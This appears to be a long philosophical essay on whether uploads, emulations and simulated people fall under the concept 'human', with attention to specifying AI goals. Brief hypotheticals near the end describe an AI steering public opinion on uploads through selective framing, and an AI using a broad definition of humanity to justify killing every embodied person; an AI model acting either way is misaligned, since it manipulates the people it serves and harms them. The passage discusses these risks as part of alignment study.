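The examples from which a learner acquires the concept "human" share several hidden structures. Every ordinary person is a member of *Homo sapiens*, a mammal and an animal, and pointing at people does not show which of these kinds one means. Philosophers call this the qua problem. The organisation of a human mind is arguably another hidden structure, since labellers can't see it and scientists might discover it, and a successful upload would have it too. The biological boundary is also unclear, because many philosophers of biology define a species by descent rather than by a shared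 inner makeup. Someone grown from an entirely synthetic human genome might then count as human by genome but not by descent.

People do not always use hidden structure to decide what a word covers. "Jade" covers two chemically different minerals, as Putnam pointed out, and "human" could become a similar word if people came to use it for both biological people and uploads. The Kripke-Putnam view is a good account of "gold", but we can use it to decide whether uploads are human only if we have already decided that "human" works like "gold" and that the relevant structure is biological.

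Richard Boyd's account of kinds suits biology better. On his view, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that underlying mechanisms tend to keep together. No single property is necessary. For humans, the cluster includes a certain anatomy, a long childhood, language and a certain kind of mind, and the mechanisms include reproduction, bodily development and upbringing. A person who never learns to speak is still human because they have the rest of the cluster.

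An upload has much of the mental part of the cluster and almost none of the bodily part. The mechanism also differs, because software maintains properties that a living body used to maintain. This makes the upload a borderline case. On Boyd's account we should expect such cases, because a natural kind can have blurred edges and be no less real. So a perfect learner might discover the cluster, understand exactly what holds it together, and correctly report that uploads are neither clearly in nor clearly out. But an AI dividing electricity between a hospital and a computer full of uploads would still have to decide whether to treat the uploads as human.

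### Several boundaries close together

The world may offer too many natural boundaries rather than too few. At least five pass close to "human":

| Boundary | Adult | Newborn | Dog | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of *Homo sapiens* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Being with a human kind of mind | Yes | Yes, an immature one | No | Yes, if the copy works |
| Person, able to reason and think about its own past and future | Yes | Not yet | Probably not | Yes, if the copy works |
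| Sentient being, able to feel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Agent, able to pursue goals | Yes | To some degree | Yes | Yes, if the copy works |

If the examples are only adults labelled "human" and chairs labelled "not human", all five boundaries fit. Other ordinary cases, such as newborns and dogs, narrow the options. Labelling newborns "human" counts against "person", and labelling dogs "not human" rules out "sentient being" and "agent". That leaves the species and the human kind of mind, which give the same result for every ordinary case in the table but different results for uploads.

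The surviving boundaries may also be the wrong ones for the goal. Designers who want an AI to prevent suffering probably want it to spare dogs, so sentience would serve them better than either boundary. The word "us" is similarly ambiguous. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks what "us" stands for in the warning that AI may kill us all, and why it could not include superintelligent AI. He connects the question to theories of what we fundamentally are. An upload might be one of us if we are minds, but not if we are animals.

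A commenter on Wentworth's post doubts that natural abstractions would capture all human concepts equally well. The concept "tree" depends mostly on trees, but "justice" also depends on human social instincts, which come from a long and accidental evolutionary history. "Human" seems to be like "tree" when a biologist uses it, and more like "justice" when people use it to mark out who deserves protection. Wentworth once gave a probability of at least 85 per cent that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he was less sure about human values themselves.

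Unwanted concepts can be natural too. A comment on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* points out that even if "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems good but is actually bad" is one too. "Seems human to people" would be a useful concept for an AI that regularly deals with people, and a designer looking inside the system for "human" could find that concept instead.

### Concepts for things that do not exist yet

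Byrnes raised a different doubt in an online exchange with Wentworth. A powerful AI will consider plans that change the world, such as inventing the technology for uploads. To judge such a plan, it must evaluate the world the plan would create. Its concept of "human" must therefore be well defined both today and in any future it might bring about, including futures that contain things nobody has yet imagined. Byrnes was mildly sceptical that anyone could define concepts that robustly.

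Wentworth replied that new concepts will still be the same type of thing as old ones. Someone from a desert tribe may have no concept of snow but can understand it when they see it. As long as people could understand an AI's new concepts, it should be possible to model how people would value them.

Byrnes then imagined someone knocking on his door, explaining what an upload is, and asking his permission to make some. He would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and above all notice which thoughts made him feel sympathy. An AI with humanlike social drives could do the same, but anyone able to build one would arguably have solved the whole safety problem already. Wentworth thought that the AI needed only a good enough model of human reasoning, without the drives. He weakly expected that whatever generates human values can be separated from the rest of human thought.

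Byrnes's objection seems to me the stronger in one respect, because snow was already a definite thing before the traveller met it, while there may be no existing fact about the moral standing of uploads to discover.

 

Another participant in the discussion proposed fixing in advance the AI's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. The designers would force the system to represent the world as, say, objects in three-dimensional space. They could then write their goal directly in those terms, without training a classifier to find the right concept and hoping that it keeps working. Such a system would not confuse happy people with pictures of happy people, because a person and a picture are different objects in space.

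The proposal concedes that the system would probably not regard uploads as people unless someone explicitly programmed it to. Programmers could do that for uploads, which people have already thought of, but not for cases that nobody foresees. Byrnes also doubted that objects in space were a promising starting point, since people care about things like honesty that are hard to describe in terms of objects in space. Still, the proposal has one clear merit, which is that designers could read the system's answer about uploads from its code before they switched it on.

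### Translating a goal into a new world model

If designers let the ontology change, they need a way to carry the goal across. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, offers one. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one. Suppose the old model has a set of states O₀, the new one has O₁, and the utility function U assigns a value to each old state. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones and values each new state by

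U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) × U(r)

Here φ(r | s) is the probability that the map assigns new state s to old state r, so the new state's value is a weighted average of the values of the old states it resembles.

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a second map, from old states to new ones. A search procedure adjusts both maps until each model simulates the other as closely as possible. The two models should agree about what each action leads to and what the agent's sensors will show.

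His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five. The best map from ten runs of the search matches the old ends with the new ones and splits the new middle place almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two old middle places. The right-hand end gets a utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, which preserves the agent's original goal.

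The example works because the goal concerns a place that both corridors clearly have. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second of the four places, the new middle place would have scored 0.503. An upload may be more like that middle place. If the map splits an upload evenly between "human" and "not human", and the goal is to have as many humans as possible, two uploads count as about one living person, even though nobody chose that ratio.

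The split also depends on facts that have little to do with whether the goal "protect humans" should cover an upload. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled their states, so the search matches states by what the agent can sense and do. An upload behaves much like a person to an agent that deals with the world through text messages, but looks like a cabinet of electronics to one that has only a camera. Armstrong's refactoring condition constrained the new reward only where the old model already applied, whereas de Blanc's map gives every new state a value, including those with no real counterpart in the old model.

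De Blanc presents the method as a starting point, not a solution. He calls it ad hoc, and it works only for models with finitely many states and becomes impractical to compute for large ones. He also describes a harder version of the problem, in which the agent has a single model, its designers have given utilities for only some of the states, and the agent must generalise to the rest. An AI whose examples of "human" are all ordinary faces this version. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

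## How have people extended "human" to new cases?

Medicine and technology have already produced several cases that older usage of "human" did not cover, and how people responded to them is the kind of record de Blanc wanted to study. This record matters most if the right extension of "human" is the one people would endorse. An AI has something definite to predict if people who face a new case reach the same verdict and keep to it, but there may be no single extension they would endorse if their verdicts depend on chance circumstances.

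### Brain death

The old signs of death no longer always occurred together once mechanical ventilators spread through hospitals in the 1950s. A ventilator could keep oxygen in the blood, and so keep the heart beating, in a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed that doctors treat such patients as dead. The patient had to show no response to stimuli, no movement or unaided breathing, and no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the result, and doctors were to repeat the tests a day later. The committee gave two practical reasons for a new definition, rather than a discovery about what death is. Patients who would never recover were a burden on their families and on hospitals that needed the beds, and the old definition could cause controversy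 when surgeons wanted organs for transplantation.

The judgment that brain-dead patients are dead has largely held, though the reasons given for it have held up less well. A model statute of 1981 gave American states two standards for death: the irreversible end of circulation and breathing, or the irreversible end of all functions of the entire brain. Every state now accepts brain death in some form. That same year, a presidential commission argued that a body without a working brain is no longer an integrated whole. The neurologist Alan Shewmon then collected cases of brain-dead patients whose bodies, on ventilators, kept healing wounds and fighting infections, in one case for more than a decade. In 2008 another presidential council accepted that the old argument had failed, but most of its members defended the same judgment with a new argument.

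People still disagree about some cases of brain death. Some patients who meet every bedside test for brain death still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates hormones, so not all functions of the brain have ended. The commission that drafts model state laws began revising the statute in 2021 and stopped in 2023 without agreement. The verdict can also differ between states. Doctors in California declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath brain dead in December 2013. Her family took her to New Jersey, where doctors may not declare brain death against a patient's religious beliefs. She has two death certificates, dated four and a half years apart.

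Doctors largely agree about what has stopped working in a brain-dead patient. They and others disagree about whether this amounts to death, and further physiological findings haven't resolved that disagreement. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion piece on AI laws in The Regulatory Review, cites legal definitions of death as an example of law that rests on broad scientific agreement, which is fair only as far as the physiology is concerned.

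### Embryos and embryo models

In an ordinary pregnancy, an embryo comes from a fertilised egg, has a human genome and is developing towards birth. After in vitro fertilisation was introduced, laboratories held some embryos that had the first two features but not the third, because nobody intended to place them in a womb. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that research on an embryo stop fourteen days after fertilisation, and Parliament made this limit law in 1990. At about fourteen days the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, and soon the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee declined to say when an embryo becomes a person and instead considered how people ought to treat it. It also admitted that it wanted an exact limit partly to calm public anxiety.

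The limit spread, and most countries still prohibit growing embryos for longer, according to BioNews' *ISSCR Embryo Models Working Group*. But for decades it restricted almost no research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for that long. In 2016 two teams came within a day or two of the limit. Five years later, according to Williams's *Human Stem Cell Research Guidelines Updated*, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body whose guidelines have no legal force, removed the limit from its recommendations. The rule's long stability is therefore weak evidence that people had found the right boundary.

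Embryo models separate the features further, because they resemble an embryo at some stage but form without fertilisation. Researchers make them from stem cells, which assemble into embryo-like structures. A rule that counts days from fertilisation therefore can't be applied to them. From 2021 the ISSCR divided the models into "integrated" and "non-integrated", and asked for closer review of the integrated ones. A non-integrated model reproduced only some aspects of the embryo and might, for example, lack the cells that support it. The ISSCR's *Glossary* now lists "non-integrated" as a term retired in 2025.

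The 2025 update also widened oversight of embryo models and banned using them for ectogenesis (growing a fetus outside a body), according to BioNews' *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis*. ISSCR (2025) left the rest of the guidelines as they were in 2021, so the society's guidance on embryo culture still differs from the law in most countries. The ban on ectogenesis makes it less likely that anyone will have to decide whether a sufficiently complete model would be a human embryo, but it doesn't answer that question.

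### State laws on AI personhood

Before chatbots, anything that could hold a fluent conversation also had a living human body. The Regulatory Review counts at least nine US state legislatures that have responded to chatbots with bills or laws denying AI systems personhood, consciousness or moral status. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

As introduced, *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) had unusually explicit definitions. It defined a human being as an individual living member of the species *Homo sapiens*, including the unborn from fertilisation onwards. It excluded artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and machines of any type from the terms "person", "natural person" and "life". The bill became law in April 2026. The summary of the enacted version on FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, mentions only the exclusion from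 "person". That term still includes corporations, so a company in Tennessee can be a person without being human, and the law does little to change the everyday concept "human".

The sponsors' reasons mostly concern products that exist now. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists the reasons in its title. According to Evans's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), the Ohio sponsor wants to stop people from avoiding responsibility by blaming their AI. But he has also appealed to the belief that humans bear God's image. In Oklahoma, the sponsor of a similar bill, which passed the House 94 to 2, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

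These reasons have little to do with uploads, but the definitions would probably cover uploads anyway. An upload is software, so Tennessee's law would exclude it from "person" even if it remembered living as a human. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, which a working upload would do, and provides that no AI system shall count as conscious. A court might still decide that the legislators did not have copied people in mind. The quoted definitions also don't settle the status of a living person who replaces part of their brain with hardware.

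It is not yet clear whether the laws will last. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights organisation, has challenged Utah's, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026. The Regulatory Review points out that none of the laws has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. It also cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. It objects that the bills would have the same wording whether they were right or wrong about AI consciousness, and that they include no way to correct a mistake. For animal sentience, Britain instead has a standing committee that advises Parliament as the science changes.

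### No definition foresees every case

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave the name *open texture* to the weakness that all three cases exposed. According to *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019), a word has open texture if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the world determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined going next door to check that a cat is there. He sees it, strokes it and hears it purr. Then the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Nothing in the past use of "cat" settles whether this is a very odd cat or a new species.

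Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can make it precise by agreeing that a man is tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. They can't remove open texture this way, because they don't know where the next gap in a definition will appear. Waismann thought even "gold" had open texture, since a substance might one day pass every chemical test for gold and yet give off a new kind of radiation. "Mother" was definite in ordinary use until one woman could supply the egg, another carry the pregnancy and a third bring up the child.

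Shapiro and Roberts describe three ways for a community to respond when such a case turns up. It can decide the case, as most countries did with brain death. It can let the word take on several senses, as lawyers have with "person". Or it can coin new terms, as scientists did with "embryo model". The last two are of limited help to an AI with a goal, because a system told to protect humans may learn the new term and use it correctly without knowing whether to protect what the term covers.

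### The order in which cases arrive

The philosopher Mark Wilson described people on an isolated island who have a word for birds and then see their first aeroplane. Jackman (1999) develops the example in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*. At first, the only things that fly on the island are birds, which the islanders call "aves". They believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive.

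Suppose an islander called Edwin first sees an aeroplane in the air. He calls it an "ave" without hesitation, and when it lands and he finds that it is a machine, he concludes that some aves are not alive. If he had first seen it on the ground, he would have taken it for a lifeless object and so not an ave, and when it took off he would have concluded that some things besides aves can fly. "Ave" ends up covering aeroplanes in the first case and only birds in the second, but in both cases Edwin believes that he is using the word as he always has.

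Zoologists' use of the name "Grant's zebra" is a similar case. Naturalists introduced the name around 1820 for a zebra of Kenya, and a few years later they called a different-looking one from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and blend gradually into each other. Jackman argues that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have applied "Grant's zebra" to the whole species. The Kenyan animals have striped feet and the southern ones do not, so a remark made in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet is true as the name was actually used, but would have been false if the name had come to cover the whole species.

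The four-feature example from earlier shows how the same thing could happen to "human". Suppose a community classifies each new case by the settled case it most resembles. An upload has a human-like mind and childhood memories but no human cells or human parents, so it matches ordinary adults on two features and chairs on two, which is a tie. But suppose the community first classifies a simulated person, who has a human-like mind and none of the other features. The simulated person matches chairs on three features and adults on one, so the community calls it "not human". The upload then matches the simulated person on three features, so the community calls it "not human" too.

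In another history, the first arrival is a woman who was born in the ordinary way and has gradually replaced all her human cells with artificial parts. She matches ordinary adults on three features, so she is human. The upload matches her on three, so it is human too. The community used the same sensible rule both times. If it had settled both earlier cases before it met the upload, there would have been another tie, at three matches each.

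Real communities can revise earlier verdicts, which weakens the effect. But laws change slowly, and chatbots have arrived before uploads. Legislators who wanted to stop companies from blaming their software have denied software legal recognition. They might have chosen a different rule if the first program considered for recognition had been a copy of someone's late husband.

### Votes for women and the missing Neanderthals

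Armstrong is more hopeful. One of his favourite examples on AXRP is the path from "all men are created equal", in the American Declaration of Independence, to votes for women. He concedes that the result flatly contradicts what its drafters wrote and intended, but he sees a fairly direct historical and moral connection between the two, and he counts it as a successful extrapolation of a moral value.

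The example shows that people can extend a principle far beyond what its writers intended and be glad they did. It is weaker evidence about uploads, because women in 1776 were clear cases of "human", with every feature on which being human might depend. The dispute was over whether the men in power would apply their principle to people it plainly covered. The extension can also look more inevitable in hindsight than it was. Armstrong himself says that if people started again from their raw feelings about fairness, they might arrive at a concept quite unlike legal equality and organise a society around that.

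He also cautions that human rights have been fairly easy to extend partly because there is a clear gap between humans and everything else. The fiercest fights are over embryos and fetuses, where there is no such gap. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, with minds that differed from ours and perhaps different values, human rights would have been much harder to define. So we may have succeeded so far more because the difficult cases went extinct than because we are good at extending concepts.

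Armstrong mentions two options: draw the boundary generously, or prevent the troublesome cases from existing. The ban on ectogenesis takes the second approach to embryo models. An AI could do the same by refusing to help create uploads until people had agreed about them, but this policy would not help once someone else had made one.

### Discovery or choice?

On one reading, these histories describe a kind of discovery. Jackman defends *temporal externalism*, the view that later use of a word helps determine what it meant all along. He thinks a word belongs to a practice that extends through time, and later speakers help make that practice what it is, without causing anything in the past. On this view, Edwin is right in each history about what he always meant. Campaigners for women's votes could likewise say that they had found out what equality required, and a future society that welcomed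 uploads could say that "human" had always covered them.

On Jackman's account, a word's extension is *settled* at a given moment if it comes out the same in every history that continues from that moment. If the future is open, "human" is settled for uploads today only if every such history ends in the same verdict. Edwin's case gives a reason to doubt that it is settled, whatever surveys find about present opinion.

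On the other reading, people reach a case their concept does not cover, choose an answer for practical reasons and later describe it as what they meant all along. The Harvard committee's concern with hospital beds and transplants fits this reading well. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?*, a paper critical of temporal externalism, objects that Edwin would need a stable understanding of "ave" that somehow already allowed for events that had not happened. "Water" can refer to whatever is in the lakes because it is already there to be discovered, but before the first aeroplane arrives, the island has nothing comparable for "ave" to refer to.

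The choice reading seems closer to the truth. The best evidence is that Edwin feels he has found out what he always meant in both histories, even though he reaches opposite answers, so the feeling can't show that he discovered anything. But his choice was limited. Jackman holds that a word can develop without changing its meaning only if the development keeps enough of people's firmly held beliefs about it and doesn't give up many more of those beliefs than some alternative would. Edwin could have ended up with "bird" or "flying thing", but not with "fish".

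If "human" works the same way, an AI that tried to predict what people would endorse might find several answers, any of which people would accept and defend if they reached it. A capable AI could also influence which one they reached. It might introduce the public to uploads through a widow talking with a copy of her husband, or through a company running ten thousand copies of one cheap worker. Both introductions could be entirely truthful, and each might leave people with a different idea of what they had always meant by "human".

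## Do uploads and simulated people count as human?

A company could use the same technology to make the widow's companion and the ten thousand cheap workers. Someone who asks whether either of them counts as human may have any of three questions in mind:

- *Kind*: is this a human being?
- *Identity*: is this the same person as the one whose brain the company copied?
- *Moral standing*: does what happens to it matter for its own sake?

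Whether an upload is human, whether it matters morally, and whether it is the same person as the original are separate questions. Identical twins are both human and both matter, but they are two people. A dog matters without being human. A simulated person has no original, so only the first two questions apply to it.

The question an AI has to answer depends on its goal. Suppose Alice is dying and asks an AI to scan her brain, which will destroy it, and run the copy on a computer. An AI whose goal is to keep Alice alive needs to know whether the copy would be Alice, because that determines whether the scan would treat her or kill her. An AI whose goal is to protect humans also has to decide whether anyone may switch the copy off once it is running. Its designers probably chose the word "humans" because they cared about moral standing, and being human was a good enough sign of it in their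 examples.

### How to emulate a brain

Nobody has yet made a faithful emulation of any brain, even a worm's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into recording, mapping and running. Researchers first record neurons in a living brain to learn how the cells behave. They then map the brain's structure, which destroys the brain. They fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to follow every cell from slice to slice. This gives them a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Finally, they build a computer model with the same connections, adjust it until its activity matches the recordings, and connect it to a real or simulated body.

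Zanichelli and colleagues call a system a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the original by any means, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

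Brain mapping has made the most visible progress. The cost of tracing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. In 2024 a consortium finished mapping the brain of a female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male's brain and nerve cord in September 2026 and called it the largest brain map to date. It has more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to the Italian article *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* on IlSoftware.it. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked 104 of them when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

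Recording neural activity is further behind. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's individual neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of a worm, and they miss much of the fast activity.

These gaps matter because a map of connections leaves out how strong each connection is and how it changes with learning. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what researchers measured in the leading model of the fly brain from what they assumed. They took the layout and number of connections from the map, but assumed the same firing threshold for every neuron because nobody can measure it cell by cell. Even so, when researchers switch on the model's sugar-sensing neurons,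 the activity spreads to the neuron that makes a fly extend its feeding tube. They used living flies to test the model's predictions about the neurons in between, and some predictions held up while others did not.

Larger models rely on more guesswork. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports that a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to run a model of a mouse's cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, the contacts between neurons. The model is a good demonstration of computing power, but it isn't a copy of a mouse, because nobody has a complete map of any one mouse's cortex and the team took its biological details from databases of cell types and connections.

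In November 2026 Stanford University launched a project to build what it calls a digital twin of the human brain. The team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). These scans cannot show individual neurons, so the result would be closer to the diary model than to an emulation.

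Forecasts of when human brains could be emulated differ widely. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* considers it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within a few decades. It estimates that a full map of a mouse brain is now possible in about five years for $100 million, whereas in 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated up to 17 years and at least $7 billion. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), by the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad, says that detailed emulations of the human brain may not be feasible for decades, if ever, though AI could speed up the research.

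### The fly that was not an upload

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a display of flickering neurons beside a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates sensory neurons in the brain model. The activity spreads through about 140,000 simplified neurons. Software then reads a small set of neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. According to the account, the simulation largely lacks learning, hormones and internal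 states such as hunger.

A rebuttal, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, points out that the body model could already walk, groom and feed. A short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the whole brain, and the video would look much the same. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that a University of Washington team then made the same point with an experiment. They connected a model of a worm's nervous system, with about 300 neurons, to a virtual fly's body, trained the link between them by trial and error, and got the fly to walk. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed that his company's fly was not a full copy and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

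An AI that identified uploads by their behaviour would have mistaken Eon's fly for an upload. It would make this mistake more easily with people, because chatbots trained on human writing already talk much like people.

Eon's chief executive defended the announcement by saying that uploading comes in levels. According to the rebuttal, every model that uses anatomical data would then be a partial upload. The rebuttal's view is that "upload" is a claim about identity, as with an uploaded photograph, where the file on the computer *is* the photograph. I think both sides have a point. The accuracy of a copy clearly comes in degrees, but Alice will want a yes or no when she asks whether she will wake up.

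### Six cases and five criteria

The table applies five criteria to uploads and similar cases. "Species" means being a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. "Continuity" means that memories, character and intentions carry on from an earlier person. "Organisation" means that the parts of the mind affect one another as they do in a human brain. "Descent" means having human parents, or being a copy of someone who had them.

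| Case | Species | Continuity | Organisation | Consciousness | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual replacement of neurons in a living body | Probably | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| One upload from a destructive scan | No | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | By copying |
| Several copies of one person | No | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | By copying |
| Lossy emulation, which leaves out details | No | Partial | Partial | Disputed | By copying |
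| Simulated person | No | No earlier person | Yes, if designed that way | Disputed | No |
| Chatbot imitating someone | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Doubtful | Only through the person's words |

The answer in the first row is only "probably" because it depends on what keeps an organism in existence. Sauchelli cites a view on which an organism continues to exist as long as its internal organisation is continuous enough, even if it has no unchanging core. On that view, a woman with artificial neurons is as much a member of the species as a woman with an artificial hip.

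The consciousness column is the most contested. The philosopher David Chalmers argues for filling most of it with "yes". If surgeons replaced Alice's neurons one at a time with chips that responded to every signal exactly as the neurons did, she would still say that the coffee smells good, because the cells that control her speech would receive the same signals as before. If her experience were fading, she would be badly wrong about her own mind while remaining alert and rational. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, and concludes that anything with the right organisation is conscious, whatever it is made of.

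Opponents reply that a model of a process often lacks the effects of the process. John Searle's example is that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. According to integrated information theory, a scientific theory of consciousness, experience depends on how the hardware is physically connected, so an ordinary computer would have almost none, however good its program. If that theory is right, Alice with chips wired like neurons could be conscious while her upload on a company's servers was not, even though both would answer every question identically.

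Much depends on which details the lossy emulation is missing. One commenter on the rebuttal argues that brains probably tolerate a lot of error, because artificial networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off their numbers. Another replies that such damage is mostly random, so its effects tend to cancel out, whereas an emulator that leaves out one kind of chemical signal makes the same error everywhere. The second commenter estimates that about a microgram of LSD in the brain can change a person's whole state of mind. A lossy emulation of Alice might be Alice with some gaps in her memory, or a different person who is permanently delirious.

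The last row is open to dispute. *3. Uploading*, a forum essay on the ethics of uploads, would accept a language model as an upload if developers trained it on enough data about one person and its behaviour closely matched that person's. The essay's author thinks the technical details hardly matter, but the diary example suggests they do. A chatbot's statement that it misses its children is also weak evidence of feeling, because its training text includes many similar statements by people.

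### Would Alice survive?

Chalmers also gives an argument on each side of the identity question.

To see why a person might not survive uploading, suppose a company scans Dave without harming him and starts the upload. Dave gets up and goes home, so the upload is surely someone else. But if the company had destroyed his brain during the scan, the upload would have been exactly the same, so it would not have been Dave in that case either.

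To consider whether a person could survive uploading, suppose surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. He notices nothing, and it is hard to believe that any particular month kills him. After 100 months his brain is entirely artificial, and he is still Dave. The surgeons could do the same work in 100 days, or 100 seconds. At the limit, they would replace the whole brain at once, which is much like a destructive upload.

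Both arguments have a weak step. The argument against survival assumes that what happens to the old brain cannot affect whether the upload is Dave. Some philosophers deny this and say that a person continues as whatever later thing is the closest continuation of them. The argument for survival resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to make the difference, yet the heap is eventually gone. Chalmers is more confident about survival when the uploading is gradual.

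In 2020 David Chalmers and David Bourget ran the PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers. More than half thought, or leaned towards thinking, that someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation dies. About a quarter favoured survival. The question was about identity, so the answers do not show how many of the philosophers would call the upload human. Someone who thinks that the scan kills the original person can also think that it creates a new person with the same memories, whom it would be wrong to harm.

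Derek Parfit argued that we worry too much about identity, and that what matters is whether someone in the future continues our psychology, even if that person isn't strictly us. In his best-known case, surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into a new body. Two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two people and he was one. Neither has a better claim than the other, so presumably neither is him. But if only one half had survived the operation, most of us would say that the man had survived. Parfit thought the success of the second transplant could hardly make the outcome as bad as death.

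This gives Alice a reason to be less afraid of the scan, and it makes sense of the row with several copies, since each copy could have what matters. It is less useful to an AI that has to count people. Suppose a company makes ten thousand copies of a worker and the AI's goal is to protect as many humans as possible. *3. Uploading* proposes that the copies share one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth, which they inherit from the original body. Sharing a vote is sensible, since otherwise anyone with enough computers could win an election. But if the copies also share one unit of moral worth, each counts for one ten-thousandth of a person, and an AI would have almost no reason to stop someone from tormenting one of them. The rule would also give nothing to a simulated person, who never had a body to inherit from.

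### Who belongs to humanity?

Biological objections to uploading usually start from animalism, the view that each of us is a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. On that view, Alice would die in the scan. Sauchelli contrasts animalism with the psychological approach, which says we are minds or selves. Its supporters point out that many people think that if surgeons moved their working brain to a new body, they would wake up in that body. That judgment gives uploading only limited support, because a transplanted brain is still the same living organ. Someone who believes that we go where our brains go can accept the transplant and still deny that any of Alice reaches the computer.

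Animalism would not give an AI a complete goal either. Sauchelli describes one version on which a human organism continues to exist after it stops functioning, so a corpse may still be one of us. An AI told to preserve "us" would need another reason to prefer living people to corpses.

Some writers on existential risk use "humanity" more widely than animalists would. Sauchelli quotes Toby Ord, who includes any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to, and Hilary Greaves, who would not be troubled merely because our descendants had evolved into another species. Sauchelli thinks they need a definition wide enough to include such descendants and narrow enough to exclude a dangerous AI. Ord's wording seems too wide. If we built a superintelligent AI that was a moral agent, and it killed everyone with a human body, humanity would have survived by his definition. An AI with the goal "prevent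 human extinction" could use the same definition to justify the killing.

Sauchelli suggests that evolved descendants should count as human only if they have both a proper line of ancestry and most of the traits we regard as crucial to who we are. An upload would have many of those traits. It is harder to say whether copying is a kind of ancestry, because biologists have never needed to decide.

Bradley and Saad describe a fictional scenario, set in 2080, in which a company called OpenMind scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and builds an emulation called Emma, whose initial settings are mostly averages across the volunteers. She is incoherent at first, but after the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error she has a consistent mind, at least as able as an ordinary adult's. She isn't an upload, because no volunteer could claim to have become her, and she isn't quite a simulated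 person, because she was built from scans of thousands of real brains.

OpenMind is still far from being able to upload a particular person. If real research followed the same course, people would have to decide whether emulations are human, and whether they matter morally, well before anyone faced Alice's choice.

### Can an AI predict the verdict without sharing the feelings?

An AI could try to settle the question by predicting what people would decide. In the exchange described earlier, Wentworth thought an AI could predict a woman's verdict on emulations ("ems") without having her drives.

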